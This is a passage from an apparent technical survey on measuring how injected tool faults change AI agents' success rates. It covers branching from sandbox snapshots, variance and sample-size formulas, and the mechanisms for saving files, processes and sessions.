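|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track, many steps left | 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| On track, few steps left | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Already off track | 30% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
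| Average | | 0.665 | 0.52 | 0.145 |

Branching from a single episode could give an effect of 0.05, 0.60 or zero. Each would be correct for its state, but none is close to the average of 0.145. The off-track state has the lowest recovery rate, 10%, even though the timeout does no harm there, so ranking states by recovery rate would direct training at the wrong one.

Some researchers try to fix this by counting only runs that succeed without the fault. In the example, suppose a clean continuation succeeds and the experimenter then samples a faulted continuation from the same state. The faulted continuation fails 30% of the time, about twice the average effect. Part of the gap is chance, because a second clean continuation would also fail 12% of the time. The rest arises because selecting on success gives less weight to the off-track state, where the fault can't do any harm.

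### Experiments that rerun the agent

No published study appears to fork a live sandbox at the moment of a tool fault and sample continuations with and without the fault. The closest experiments on faults rerun the agent or replay its recorded actions.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) built a workbench that first runs an agent on its real tools and stores every response. It then reruns the agent from the start and answers matching calls with the stored responses, but changes one of them. Any call that isn't in the store goes to the live tool. A developer can add a safeguard and run the agent a third time against the same fault.

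The method was applied to 12 types of fault, with 10 scenarios each. Five agent configurations passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 scenarios. Silent data faults were the hardest group, with average pass rates of about 4 to 5 out of 10 for stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty results. In one scenario, the tool returned India's 2011 census figure instead of a current population figure, and three of the five configurations presented it as current. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but the pass rate on stale data stayed at 3 out of 10.

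AgentCheck holds the tool responses before the fault constant, but it doesn't restore a saved state. The agent has to generate the steps before the fault again, and the two runs match up to the fault only if it makes the same choices in both. Mazumder and Lia set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to 0. A repeat of 36 scenarios gave identical verdicts. If the policy sampled its actions, as in training, the steps before the fault would often differ between runs.

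The stored responses preserve what the agent reads but not the effects of its calls. If the clean run books a flight, the booking still exists when a later run starts making live calls, unless someone resets the server. Mazumder and Lia recommend read-only or sandboxed servers for live comparisons.

The pass counts don't measure fault effects either, because each configuration ran once per arm and the checks test how the agent handled the fault. Under a timeout, for example, an agent passes if it acknowledges the failure and doesn't invent an answer, even if it doesn't finish the task. A verifier that scores the task would give that run a 0.

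#### Paired runs with and without a fault

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) comes closer to estimating a difference in success. Before the agent's first tool call executes, the injector replaces one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London, so the agent receives a correct answer to a query it didn't make. Gurram paired each of these runs with a fault-free run of the same model on the same task, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models.

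The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an average effect of 22.0 percentage points with a 95% interval of 18.4 to 25.5. In 286 pairs only the faulted run was wrong, and in 47 only the clean run was. The wrong argument is unlikely to have helped, so those 47 pairs mostly reflect chance differences between runs.

Both runs start from the beginning, so this is the full-episode method with one pair per task and model. Repeating the prefix does little harm here because the fault hits the first tool call, so the prefix is short. But the pairs still include runs in which the agent never calls a tool. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, and its error rate hardly changed, from 94.9% to 95.4%. A score based only on that difference would rank it among the most robust models. Branching would have excluded the runs without a tool call because they have no branch point.

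Gurram also shows how much the estimated effect depends on scoring. The figures above come from a program that checks the calls, their arguments and the values in the answer. When a panel of three language models judged the same pairs, the estimated effect fell to 2.5 points. The judges compared answers with reference texts that described the task without giving the correct result, and they marked most answers wrong in both arms.

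Sah and colleagues also ran pairs of full episodes, 2,880 of them, with the same random seed in both runs. Two small Llama models attempted 12 workflows. They succeeded in 83.5% of clean runs and in 39.0% of runs with a lost acknowledgment. This makes it possible to compare two of the quantities above on real data:

| Study | Success without the fault | Success with the fault | Average effect | Recovery among pairs with a clean success |
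|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurram | 47.6% | 25.5% | 22.0 points | 44.6% |
| Sah and colleagues | 83.5% | 39.0% | 44.5 points | 46.7% |

The recovery rates are nearly equal, but the average effect in Sah and colleagues' study is twice that in Gurram's. Gurram's agents failed more than half of the tasks even without the fault, so the fault had fewer successes to turn into failures. In Sah and colleagues' data, the faulted run failed in all 474 pairs in which the clean run failed, whereas in Gurram's data the faulted run succeeded in 47 such pairs. Shared seeds may explain some of this difference, though the models couldn't complete a few of the workflows at all.

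### Replaying recorded actions up to a fault

The largest set of single-fault injections comes from software tasks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) started with 297 episodes in which a coding agent had solved its task, as part of their work on *VERSE*, a method for improving the prompts and tools around an agent. They introduced one of 15 kinds of fault at a single step and replayed each altered episode, for 3,868 valid injections. Of these, 35.7% turned success into failure. The rate was 44–50% for faults in tool calls, logic and edits but 6.7% for faults in the agent's context. For individual kinds of fault, it ranged from 0.4% for cutting off part of the context to 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop.

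Each replay starts in a fresh container and reruns the recorded commands and file edits up to a chosen point, so the tool outputs are real and this part needs no new model calls. The agent then continues by itself, and the task's tests grade the result. Unlike forking a saved state, replay produces the right state only if the commands behave the same way each time, and it takes time to rerun them for every sample.

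These numbers apply only partly to fault effects because many of the 15 kinds alter the agent's own behaviour, for example by corrupting its arguments, deleting its decisive edit or ending the run early. These kinds resemble bad actions more than failed tools.

The 35.7% figure is also a failure rate among solved episodes, not a difference between runs with and without the fault. Wang and colleagues replayed each unaltered episode once and required it to succeed again, which removes many lucky successes. But one successful replay doesn't show that an episode would always succeed without the fault. If the success rate without the fault were 0.9 on average, the effect would be about 26 percentage points.

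Finally, the estimate depends on where the replay of recorded actions stops. If the replay continues past the fault, the agent can't respond to the fault until the replay ends. Removing context, for example, would then seem almost harmless, because recorded commands don't depend on what the model remembers. To estimate the fault's effect, the replay has to stop at the faulty result so that the policy chooses every later action.

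### Experiments that restore a state for another purpose

Several other studies contain parts of the estimator. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) defines an operation that replaces a tool result in a recorded run and then samples K continuations under the same policy, which amounts to the faulted arm. Shah checked the method on small artificial models with known answers, used mocked tools in the demonstrations, and left tools with real side effects out of scope. The paper therefore provides no evidence about faults that change files or records.

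*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) rebuilds a prefix, resumes it several times and averages the outcomes, sometimes after substituting a different action. It always executes the substituted action and deliberately avoids replacing the tool result, on the grounds that doing so would estimate a different causal quantity. The two quantities do differ, but a fault experiment needs the one estimated by replacing the result.

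In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restore a saved environment many times, but from just after an error. They collected 129 such states from agents' own mistakes, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line, and ran 12 models from them in 5,760 continuations. Without help, the best model completed only 16% of recoveries. No continuations start from before the mistake, so this recovery rate can't be used to calculate how much the mistake reduced success.

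Dokme and colleagues also found that a continuation can succeed without correcting the original error. This happened in 40 of the 84 successful continuations in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained. They demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 states, proved that none existed for 15, and could not settle the other 57. A low recovery rate may therefore be due as much to the starting state as to the agent.

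Two further studies run matched branches around a disturbance. *RippleCP* (2026) runs a coding agent towards the same later failure with and without an extra checkpoint, so the difference measures how much the checkpoint helps. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) takes a snapshot, then disturbs one branch and leaves the other alone, as a fault experiment would. But it works in a physics simulator, where the snapshot can hold the complete state and the disturbance affects simulated objects, not the result of a tool call.

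Running the full procedure on an agent sandbox would mostly mean combining existing parts. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* saves a coding agent's container as an image at regular steps and samples continuations from each image, which amounts to a clean arm. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes a sandbox that can fork while interactive tools are running, so an agent can explore alternatives without relaunching the tools. Both were designed for agents' ordinary choices and mistakes, so an experimenter would still have to hold the tool call, save the injector with the sandbox, and add the faulted arm.

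## How many continuations are needed, and how short can they be?

An experimenter with a fixed budget can sample more continuations from one branch point, or run new prefixes and branch from more states. More continuations make the estimate for that one state more precise, but estimating a fault's average harm requires more branch points because the harm differs from state to state.

The running example has so far assumed that every episode reaches step 40 in much the same state. Suppose instead that in half of the episodes the agent has already written down the fares from a second source, and in the other half it has not. The averages stay at 0.70 and 0.40, but the fault now does much more harm in some states than in others:

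| State at step 40 | Share | Value without the fault | Value with the fault | Effect | Variance of one clean score minus one faulted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares noted | 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Fares not noted | 50% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The last column is the sum of p(1 − p) for the two arms. In the first row, that is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.37.

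### Variance within states and between states

By the law of total variance, the variance of the scores is the average variance within the two kinds of state plus the variance of the two state averages. For clean scores, the average variance within a state is 0.20, and the state values of 0.80 and 0.60 have a variance of 0.01. The sum is 0.21, which matches the 0.70 × 0.30 in the full-episode calculation. For faulted scores, the variance within states is 0.15 and the variance between them is 0.09, which add up to 0.24.

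The same law applies to the estimated effect. Each branch point contributes one number, the clean average minus the faulted average. That number differs from the true average effect of 0.30 for two reasons: the state's own effect may be 0.10 or 0.50, and K continuations per arm measure it only roughly. If an experimenter branches from m separate episodes,

variance of the estimated average effect = (B + W / K) / m

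Here B is the between-state variance, meaning the variance of the true effect across states. It is 0.04 in the example, because both effects lie 0.20 from the average. W is the within-state variance, which is 0.35 in the table. Raising K shrinks only W / K, so an experimenter who branches from a single state cannot get the variance of the estimated average effect below 0.04, however many continuations they sample.

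Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for comparing two language models on a shared set of questions. Branch points correspond to the questions, and the clean and faulted arms to the two models. Miller also shows that sharing questions reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two models' average scores on each question, so it helps when both models tend to score low on the same ones.

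In the running example, the covariance between the clean and faulted values is 0.03. The difference between one clean and one faulted episode, run separately, has variance 0.45. Running one clean and one faulted continuation from the same state modestly reduces this variance to 0.45 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.39. Most of the improvement in this example has to come from sampling several continuations per prefix.

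The covariance may be larger in practice. During CRR's training, Li and colleagues grouped pairs of real and alternative runs by task, position in the episode and early actions, and measured the covariance of the two final scores within each group. The average rose from 0.044 early in training to 0.128 at the end. A score of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so a covariance of 0.128 implies a correlation of about 0.5 or more. However, the runs in these pairs differ in the agent's action, not in a tool result, and a severe fault could remove the covariance by making every faulted run fail.

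### BPO's variance theorem

*Branching Policy Optimization* applies the law of total variance to training. BPO scores each of K siblings against the average of the others, and GRPO's scoring takes nearly the same form, with K separate full episodes in place of the siblings. The theorem compares the variances of the two scores:

separate episodes: K / (K − 1) × (within-state variance + variance of V(s))

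siblings from a shared state: K / (K − 1) × within-state variance

Subtracting the average of K − 1 other scores adds 1 / (K − 1) of one score's variance, which gives the factor K / (K − 1) in both lines. Scores from separate episodes have the full variance because the episodes reach different states. Siblings start from the same state, so their scores can differ only because of what happens afterwards. Sharing a prefix therefore removes exactly the part of the variance that the prefix explains.

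How much this helps depends on how much of the outcome the prefix already determines. In the running example, the state at step 40 explains 0.01 of the 0.21 variance in clean scores (about 5%), but 0.09 of the 0.24 variance in faulted scores (about 38%). A corollary in *Branching Policy Optimization* is that later branch points remove at least as much variance as earlier ones, since a longer prefix leaves less to chance.

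The training runs are consistent with the theorem but don't test it closely. The variance of BPO's gradient norm was 0.42 times GRPO's early in training and 0.58 times near the end. A gradient also depends on which steps receive credit and how the credit spreads to earlier steps, so these ratios don't measure the prefix's share of the variance in scores.

The theorem also doesn't remove the between-state variance, B, from a fault experiment. In BPO, the advantage averages to zero over the policy's actions in every state, so the state averages don't differ. A fault's average effect does differ from state to state, and that variation remains in the estimate.

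### The best number of continuations

The formula can be combined with costs to find the cheapest K. Let P be the cost of running one prefix and c the cost of one continuation, both in steps. A branch point with K continuations in each arm costs P + 2Kc. Reaching a given variance then takes a total number of steps proportional to

(B + W / K) × (P + 2Kc) = BP + 2Wc + 2BcK + WP / K

Only the last two terms depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

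best K = √( W × P / (2 × B × c) )

An experimenter should sample more continuations per state when the prefix takes a lot of compute to generate or the outcomes are noisy. Fewer are better when each continuation takes a lot of compute or the effect varies a lot between states.

In the example, W = 0.35, B = 0.04, the prefix takes 40 steps and a continuation takes 10. The best K is √(0.35 × 40 / (2 × 0.04 × 10)) = √17.5, or about 4. With K = 4, each branch point contributes a variance of 0.04 + 0.35 / 4 = 0.1275. A standard error of 0.05 requires a variance of 0.0025, which takes 0.1275 / 0.0025 = 51 branch points. Each branch point takes 40 + 2 × 4 × 10 = 120 steps, for a total of 6,120. The full-episode method needed 18,000 steps for the same standard error, though this comparison leaves out saving and restoring the sandbox.

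The total cost changes slowly around the best K:

| Continuations per arm (K) | Branch points for a standard error of 0.05 | Steps per branch point | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 60 | 9,360 |
| 2 | 86 | 80 | 6,880 |
| 4 | 51 | 120 | 6,120 |
| 8 | 34 | 200 | 6,800 |
| 16 | 25 | 360 | 9,000 |

An experimenter who cares about a single state can ignore B. With W = 0.35, the estimate then needs only 140 continuations per arm and 2,840 steps in total, but it applies only to that state.

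For planning a study, Miller gives a formula for the sample size needed to detect an effect of size δ. With the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, it comes to

m = 7.85 × (B + W / K) / δ²

With K = 4 and the example's variances, the numerator is almost exactly 1, so an experimenter needs about 1/δ² branch points, which is 25 for an effect of 0.20, 100 for 0.10 and 400 for 0.05. The effect of a weak fault probably varies less between states than the effect in the example, so 400 may be somewhat high, but the noise within states would remain.

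#### Several faults from one snapshot

A trainer usually wants to compare several faults, and these can share a clean arm. The clean arm should then have more continuations than each faulted arm, because every estimate uses it. If the arms are about equally noisy, the best ratio is the square root of the number of faults, so with four faults the clean arm would have twice as many continuations as each faulted arm.

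Ranking faults in the same state doesn't require a clean arm. Subtracting one fault's effect from another's cancels the clean value and leaves the difference between the values after the two faults. The clean arm is still necessary for judging whether any of the faults does harm.

### Finding the two variances

The values 0.04 and 0.35 are invented, and no published study appears to report how much the effect of a tool fault varies between an agent's states. The closest measurements come from comparisons of language models.

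Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on shared questions. Wang separated noise due to sampling different answers to one question (here the within-state variance) from noise due to the choice of questions (here the between-state variance). The answer noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from answer noise. On SWE-bench Verified, with two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, it was about a sixth of that from answer noise.

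Variances are squared standard errors, so these ratios mean W is at least 4 times B in one case and about 36 times B in the other. With the example's costs, the best K would be about 3 for a ratio of 4 and between 8 and 9 for a ratio of 36. The assumed ratio of 8.75 is between 4 and 36. But two checkpoints of one model probably differ by a similar small amount on most questions, while a fault can be harmless in one state and make the agent fail in another. Fault experiments may therefore have a larger B, which would favour more branch points and fewer continuations from each.

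A pilot experiment can estimate both variances. The spread among the K scores within each arm gives W. The variance of the estimated effects across branch points gives B + W / K, so the experimenter has to subtract W / K to get B. For example, if a pilot with K = 4 gives a variance of 0.13 among the estimated effects and a W of 0.36, B is about 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04. With only 20 branch points, the 0.13 is uncertain by about a third, so the true B could be close to zero or twice the estimate.

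Choosing K from a poor guess of B adds few steps. If the true B were 0.01 or 0.16 instead of 0.04, an experimenter who kept K = 4 would use roughly 10% more steps than with the best K. The number of branch points is more sensitive to the guess because it depends directly on B + W / K, so it is worth recalculating as the data arrive.

Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the noise within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar effect on a code-reasoning test, where a lower temperature reduced the noise within questions, increased the noise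 between them, and left the total about the same. A fault experiment at temperature 0 would also measure a different policy from the one in training.

### Counting samples correctly

Continuations from one state are not independent samples of the average effect. Suppose an experimenter uses 10 branch points with 20 continuations per arm and treats the results as 200 independent pairs. The calculated standard error is √(0.39 / 200), or 0.044. The correct value is √((0.04 + 0.35 / 20) / 10), or 0.076. To avoid this error, the experimenter can estimate the effect at each branch point and compute the standard error from those 10 estimates.

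Branch points can also depend on each other, because those from the same episode share their early steps and those from the same task share its difficulty. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while grouping them by passage gave 1.34. Placing several faults along one prefix is still a good way to save steps, since the prefix runs only once, but the experimenter should then group the results by episode.

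With few continuations per arm, estimates of the average effect are also more reliable than estimates of how many states have a large effect. In the running example, the fault lowers success by at most 0.50, so it lowers success by more than 0.60 in no state. But with one continuation per arm, each estimated effect is −1, 0 or 1, and 39% of branch points would appear to pass the 0.60 threshold. With four per arm, 19% still would. Adding branch points would make these percentages more precise but would not correct them.

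Statisticians call this nested simulation, in which each outer sample needs its own inner simulation. According to *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020), the bias in such thresholded results is inversely proportional to the number of inner samples. The estimate of the average effect has no such bias, even with K = 1. Estimating how the harm is distributed therefore requires a much larger K than estimating the average.

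### Evidence from training runs

Two of the training studies varied how they divided a fixed number of branches. Both branched on actions and measured the quality of the trained policy, not the accuracy of the estimates.

*Branching Policy Optimization* compared widths from 1 to 16 siblings at each branch point on WebShop. The total stayed at about 13 final scores per task, so wider branching meant fewer branch points:

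| Siblings per branch point | Branch points per task | Success (%) | Gradient variance relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no branching) | – | 62.4 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 12 | 64.8 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 67.8 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1.7 (average) | 67.9 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.8 (average) | 66.5 | 0.55 |

Four and eight siblings did equally well, within the variation of about 1.3 points in success between training runs. The paper's theory favours two siblings and as many branch points as possible. It treats the branch points as roughly independent, but in practice they all lie on one episode, and the algorithm requires a minimum distance between them. A long episode may not have twelve decisions worth testing.

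BPO's best K matches the fault example's best K of 4 partly by coincidence. BPO's experiment counts final scores rather than steps, so it ignores the steps spent on the prefix. Siblings also serve as each other's baseline, so with only two of them, each baseline is a single noisy score. Only the general shape carries over, with losses when K is very small or very large and a flat region in between.

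Li and colleagues divided forks between decisions and samples. Their usual setting tests four decisions per episode with one alternative run each. They compared it with other divisions in a smaller experiment, in which GRPO solved 33.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is the average size of the advantages relative to their spread:

| Decisions tested per episode | Alternative runs per decision | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Signal-to-noise ratio relative to GRPO |
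|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 36.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 36.6 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 35.8 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 4 | 35.0 | 2.8 |

With four forks per episode, spreading them over four decisions gave the best policy, although using them all on one decision gave the cleanest signal. Rough scores for four decisions were apparently more useful for training than a precise score for one. However, each setting had only one training run, and results varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs in the full-length experiments, so the 1.2-point gap between the two extremes is suggestive at best.

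Using two alternative runs instead of one raised CRR's signal-to-noise ratio by only 21%. CRR compares the average of the alternative runs with a single real episode, and adding alternatives doesn't reduce the noise in that episode. If all runs are equally noisy, adding a second alternative cuts the variance of the difference only from 2 units to 1.5, which would raise the ratio by about 15%. This is another reason for a fault experiment to sample a new clean arm instead of reusing the original episode's score.

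Kazemnejad and colleagues found that a larger K improved accuracy on mathematics problems and also shortened total training time. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' conclusion about extra samples, but Li and colleagues could run only a few forks per episode and had to choose between coverage and precision. Kazemnejad and colleagues' method already estimates a value at every reasoning step, so extra continuations do not reduce its coverage.

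Applying faults during training is closer to what Li and colleagues do, and would probably work better with many branch points and few continuations from each. An experimenter who wants a reliable estimate of each fault's effect should use the formula.

### Do shared random seeds help?

The clean and faulted arms can also share random numbers. A language model uses a random number to pick each token from its predicted probabilities. If both arms receive the same random numbers, they pick the same tokens for as long as their probabilities stay close. This cancels some of the random variation in the difference between the arms.

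In the ideal case, pairing would cut the average within-state variance in the example by about half, from 0.35 to 0.17. In that case, every continuation that succeeds with the fault would also succeed without it, so the difference between paired scores would be 1 with a probability equal to the effect, and 0 otherwise. The variance would fall from 0.37 to 0.09 where the effect is 0.10, and from 0.33 to 0.25 where it is 0.50.

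Agents are unlikely to come near this ideal. The two arms read different tool results, so the model's probabilities differ from the next token onward. After a timeout, the agent may retry the call where the clean agent makes a booking. From then on, the same random number selects from unrelated options, and the two runs are about as independent as if they had different seeds. Shared noise works better for simulated robots, because each random number only slightly changes a continuous movement, so two branches can stay similar for some time. Wang calls fixed seeds brittle because they reduce noise only when the model is exactly the same. This applies to agents too, since a changed context alters a model's probabilities much as changed weights do.

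Sah and colleagues' paired runs, which shared seeds, don't settle the question, because their models would have failed some of the workflows with any seed.

Sharing a seed between the two arms might help with a silent fault in a field that the agent rarely uses, since the two texts could stay the same for many steps. It is also harmless if each of the K pairs has its own seed, because each arm is still a fair sample of the policy. If all K continuations in an arm used the same seed, they would be copies of one run. Any benefit from sharing will show up in the standard error computed from the branch-point estimates, and an experimenter can set the budget without assuming one.

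### Continuations that are short because the fault is late

The easiest way to shorten a continuation is to inject the fault late. Li and colleagues' alternative runs averaged at least 440 generated tokens, compared with about 3,200 for a full episode. Late continuations also tend to be less noisy. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their value estimates became more accurate in later steps.

Early faults take many steps to study because most of the run comes after the fault, where branching saves nothing. If the fault in the example came at step 5, the prefix would take 5 steps and each continuation 45. With the same variances, the formula gives a best K of 0.7, so an experimenter should sample only one continuation per arm at each state. A standard error of 0.05 would then take 156 branch points and 14,820 steps, more than twice as many steps as for the late fault.

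### Cutting continuations off early

An experimenter could stop each continuation after a few steps and score the work at that point. Li and colleagues tested this by cutting off CRR's alternative runs after 2, 4 or 8 steps and running the hidden tests on the repository's files as they stood. This is possible for software tasks because tests can run on unfinished work. The main experiments used full-length runs, which continue until the agent submits or reaches 50 steps.

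Cutting continuations off early can make a fault's effect look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a timeout only delays the agent, which retries and eventually succeeds as often as it would have without the fault, so the true effect is zero. If 60% of clean runs but only 20% of faulted runs have finished the task by the cut-off, the estimated effect is 0.40. Now suppose a silent fault gives the agent a wrong price, which it uses only in its last action, when it makes a booking. If the cut-off comes before any run has booked, all runs score 0 and the estimated effect is zero, although the true effect may be large.

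More samples can't remove this bias, and even a small bias can cancel the savings. Suppose a cut-off halves the late fault's continuations from 10 steps to 5 and leaves the variances unchanged. The best K rises to about 6, and a standard error of 0.05 takes 40 branch points and 4,000 steps, compared with 6,120 steps for full-length continuations. If the cut-off also introduces a bias of 0.03, keeping the total error at 0.05 requires a variance of 0.05² − 0.03² = 0.0016. That takes 62 branch points and 6,200 steps, slightly more than the full-length experiment.

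A standard way to handle cut-off runs in reinforcement learning is to follow the policy for a few steps and then use a value network to predict the final score from the state reached. The prediction takes very little compute and reduces variance because it replaces the randomness of the remaining steps, but its errors carry over into the estimate.

Using a value network to predict final scores looks risky for estimating fault effects. Kazemnejad and colleagues' network could barely rank states one step apart, and a fault experiment would require comparing two states that differ by one tool result. If the network misses a wrong price as easily as the agent does, it will predict the same score for both arms. An experimenter could check this by running a sample of continuations to the end and comparing the resulting estimate with the network's.

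Stopping early is safe when the rest of the run can't change the score. If an agent has charged a customer twice and has no way to issue a refund, a verifier that checks for duplicate charges will return 0 whatever happens next. Continuations from states with no possible fix, such as the 15 that Dokme and colleagues identified, only waste compute. Successes are harder to score early, because an agent whose files pass the tests may still break them before it submits.

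### Stopping when the two runs meet again

Engineers who study hardware errors have another way to shorten runs. They flip a bit in a simulated processor and compare the faulted run with a recording of the fault-free run at regular intervals. If the machine's complete state matches the recording, they can stop and record that the fault had no lasting effect. The processor is deterministic, so two runs in the same state will behave identically from then on.

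An agent's complete state includes the conversation. An error message stays in the text that the model reads at every later step, and a retry uses up one of the remaining steps. Even if the files and records match those of a clean run, the agent may behave differently, for example by checking later results more carefully or avoiding a tool that now works. An exact match is therefore almost impossible after a loud fault, unless the agent's software deletes old messages.

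An experimenter could still use an approximate match by stopping a faulted run once its files and records match those of a clean run, then scoring it with the clean arm's average. This assumes that the leftover text and the lost step do no harm, which may be reasonable after one timeout if 30 steps remain, but not if only two do. To test the assumption, the experimenter can let some matched runs continue to the end and check whether they succeed as often as the clean ones.

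## What must a snapshot contain, and how fast can it be taken and restored?

The calculations so far assumed that restores are instant and exact. Real snapshots take time, and no single mechanism saves everything that an agent's next steps may depend on.

### The layers of an agent's state

Suppose an agent is repairing a booking website. Before the fault arrives, it has edited source files, installed a package, started a test server, logged in to the site in a browser, and added a reservation to a remote database. The table lists the layers of this state:

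| Layer | What it includes | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Edited code, installed packages, build outputs | File layers or disk snapshots |
| Processes and memory | Servers, interpreters, open files, shell variables | Process checkpoints, virtual-machine snapshots, forks |
| Browser and database sessions | Page contents, logins, open connections | As for processes, except for connections to the outside |
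| Remote services | Records that another organisation hosts | Undo operations, or the service's own branches |
| Conversation | Messages, the pending tool call, steps left | A copy of the text and counters |
| The model's cached computation | Intermediate results for the tokens read so far | Recomputation from the text |

A snapshot of an agent that operates a graphical interface needs to include most of these layers. *TClone* (2026), which describes a way to fork graphical environments, lists browser and window state, application memory, files, terminal sessions, credentials and network context.

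The cached computation is the easiest layer to leave out of a snapshot. A language model keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has read, so that it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. The tokens and the weights determine these results, so discarding them loses no information, though recomputing them takes time. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system that recovers agent training after crashes, discards the cache when a model server fails and rebuilds it from logged tokens. Zhou, Hu and colleagues found that rebuilding took little time on a mathematics test. They also reviewed 58 reports of crashes and hangs in model-serving software, and found reason to suspect the entire cache in all but 9.

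The restored files and process state have to match each other. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents a sandbox built for frequent snapshots, explains that restoring only the files leaves a running process with contents in memory that are no longer on the disk, while restoring only the process leaves it working on files that have changed since the snapshot.

A snapshot is safest when nothing is changing. The branch point of a fault experiment qualifies because the agent has issued its call and the tool hasn't started. Generating text doesn't alter the sandbox, so a snapshot taken just after the previous tool result works equally well unless a background process is running.

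Some agents issue several tool calls in one message. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a training system for coding agents, takes snapshots only after all the calls in such a batch have finished, because no point in the agent's conversation corresponds to a half-finished batch. To study a fault in the second call, an experimenter using such a system would have to restore the state from before the batch and rerun the first call in every copy.

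### When saving the files is enough

Liu and colleagues save only the file system and the conversation. Their agent runs every tool call as a shell command that must finish before the next one starts, and they forbid background processes, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on the disk. To restore a snapshot, they start a new microVM (a small virtual machine) from the saved disk.

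*TenonAgent* (2026) sets out similar conditions for rebuilding a sandbox from files alone. Each action must run as a new process and exit, along with any processes it started. Later actions can't depend on a background server, an open connection, a shell session or an interpreter's memory. Lasting changes must stay in designated directories, and a controller outside the sandbox must store the conversation. If a task doesn't meet these conditions, TenonAgent keeps the original sandbox running.

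These rules exclude many ordinary tasks, including the website repair above. Columbia University's DAPLab argues that agents often rely on the shell's current directory, variables, activated environments and background jobs, and therefore need a terminal that persists. To support such agents, the lab released StateFork, a common interface for running the same agent on several snapshot systems, and Waypoint, one of those systems, which saves files, processes and the terminal session together. The terminal was harder to handle than the lab had expected, because a shell depends on the terminal device attached to it, and both have to survive the restore.

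DAPLab ran the same tree search on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with different snapshot systems. As a baseline, 20 independent attempts per task solved under 30% of tasks in more than two hours. Search with Docker containers, which saved only files, did about as well. Search with Waypoint reached that solve rate in under ten minutes and then passed it. A third system saved files and process memory but lost the terminal session, and it did worse than Docker. DAPLab attributes this to both slow snapshots and agents confused by the missing session, so the comparison can't separate the effect of speed from that of completeness.

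### How the mechanisms work

#### Copy-on-write file layers

Copy-on-write lets several copies share data until one changes it, then duplicates only the part that changed. Linux's overlay file system applies this to files by stacking read-only layers under one writable layer. Taking a snapshot freezes the writable layer and puts an empty one on top, and restoring returns to the earlier stack.

A snapshot of the overlay filesystem captures every file under the overlay but nothing in memory, so a running server or a shell variable is lost when the snapshot is restored. The time it takes depends on how much the agent has written since the last snapshot and hardly at all on the size of the environment. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues examined, an average step changed only about 0.005% of the file data.

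Two features of the standard overlay make it hard to take and restore snapshots quickly. First, Linux fixes the stack of layers when it mounts the file system, and can't remount the file system while the agent has files open. Dong and colleagues modified the overlay so that it switches layers in 0.19 milliseconds without remounting. Second, the standard overlay may copy a whole file when the agent edits one line. Dong and colleagues avoid this by sharing unchanged disk blocks, as do Liu and colleagues.

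#### Process checkpoints with CRIU

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is a Linux tool that freezes a group of processes, writes their memory, threads and open-file records to disk, and later rebuilds them. It doesn't save the contents of the files, so it needs a file snapshot from the same moment. A connection to an outside machine can't simply resume, because the other end is not part of the snapshot.

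Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, used CRIU snapshots to train agents that operate phone and computer interfaces. The snapshots include the browser's memory, which screenshots and saved browser data would miss. When restoring a snapshot, the system closes existing connections so that each copy can open its own. Restoring took 2.97 seconds in one environment and 3.21 seconds in the other, while repeating ten recorded actions took 15.7 and 11.3 seconds. The researchers compared observations and task scores before and after a restore, but caution that such checks don't prove the two states are identical.

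CRIU takes longer when more memory is in use. It can reduce the time by saving only the memory that has changed since the last snapshot. An average step in Dong and colleagues' tasks changed about 12% of the memory in use. But after a restore, Linux marks all of the process's memory as changed, so the next snapshot saves everything.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for undoing agents' actions, clears these marks before the restored process resumes. It also adjusts a date that CRIU checks before accepting an earlier snapshot as a starting point. With 8 GB of memory in use, this made the first snapshot after a restore 11 times faster. The speedup would help an experimenter who restores a state, lets the agent continue, and wants to branch again later in the same run.

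#### Virtual-machine snapshots

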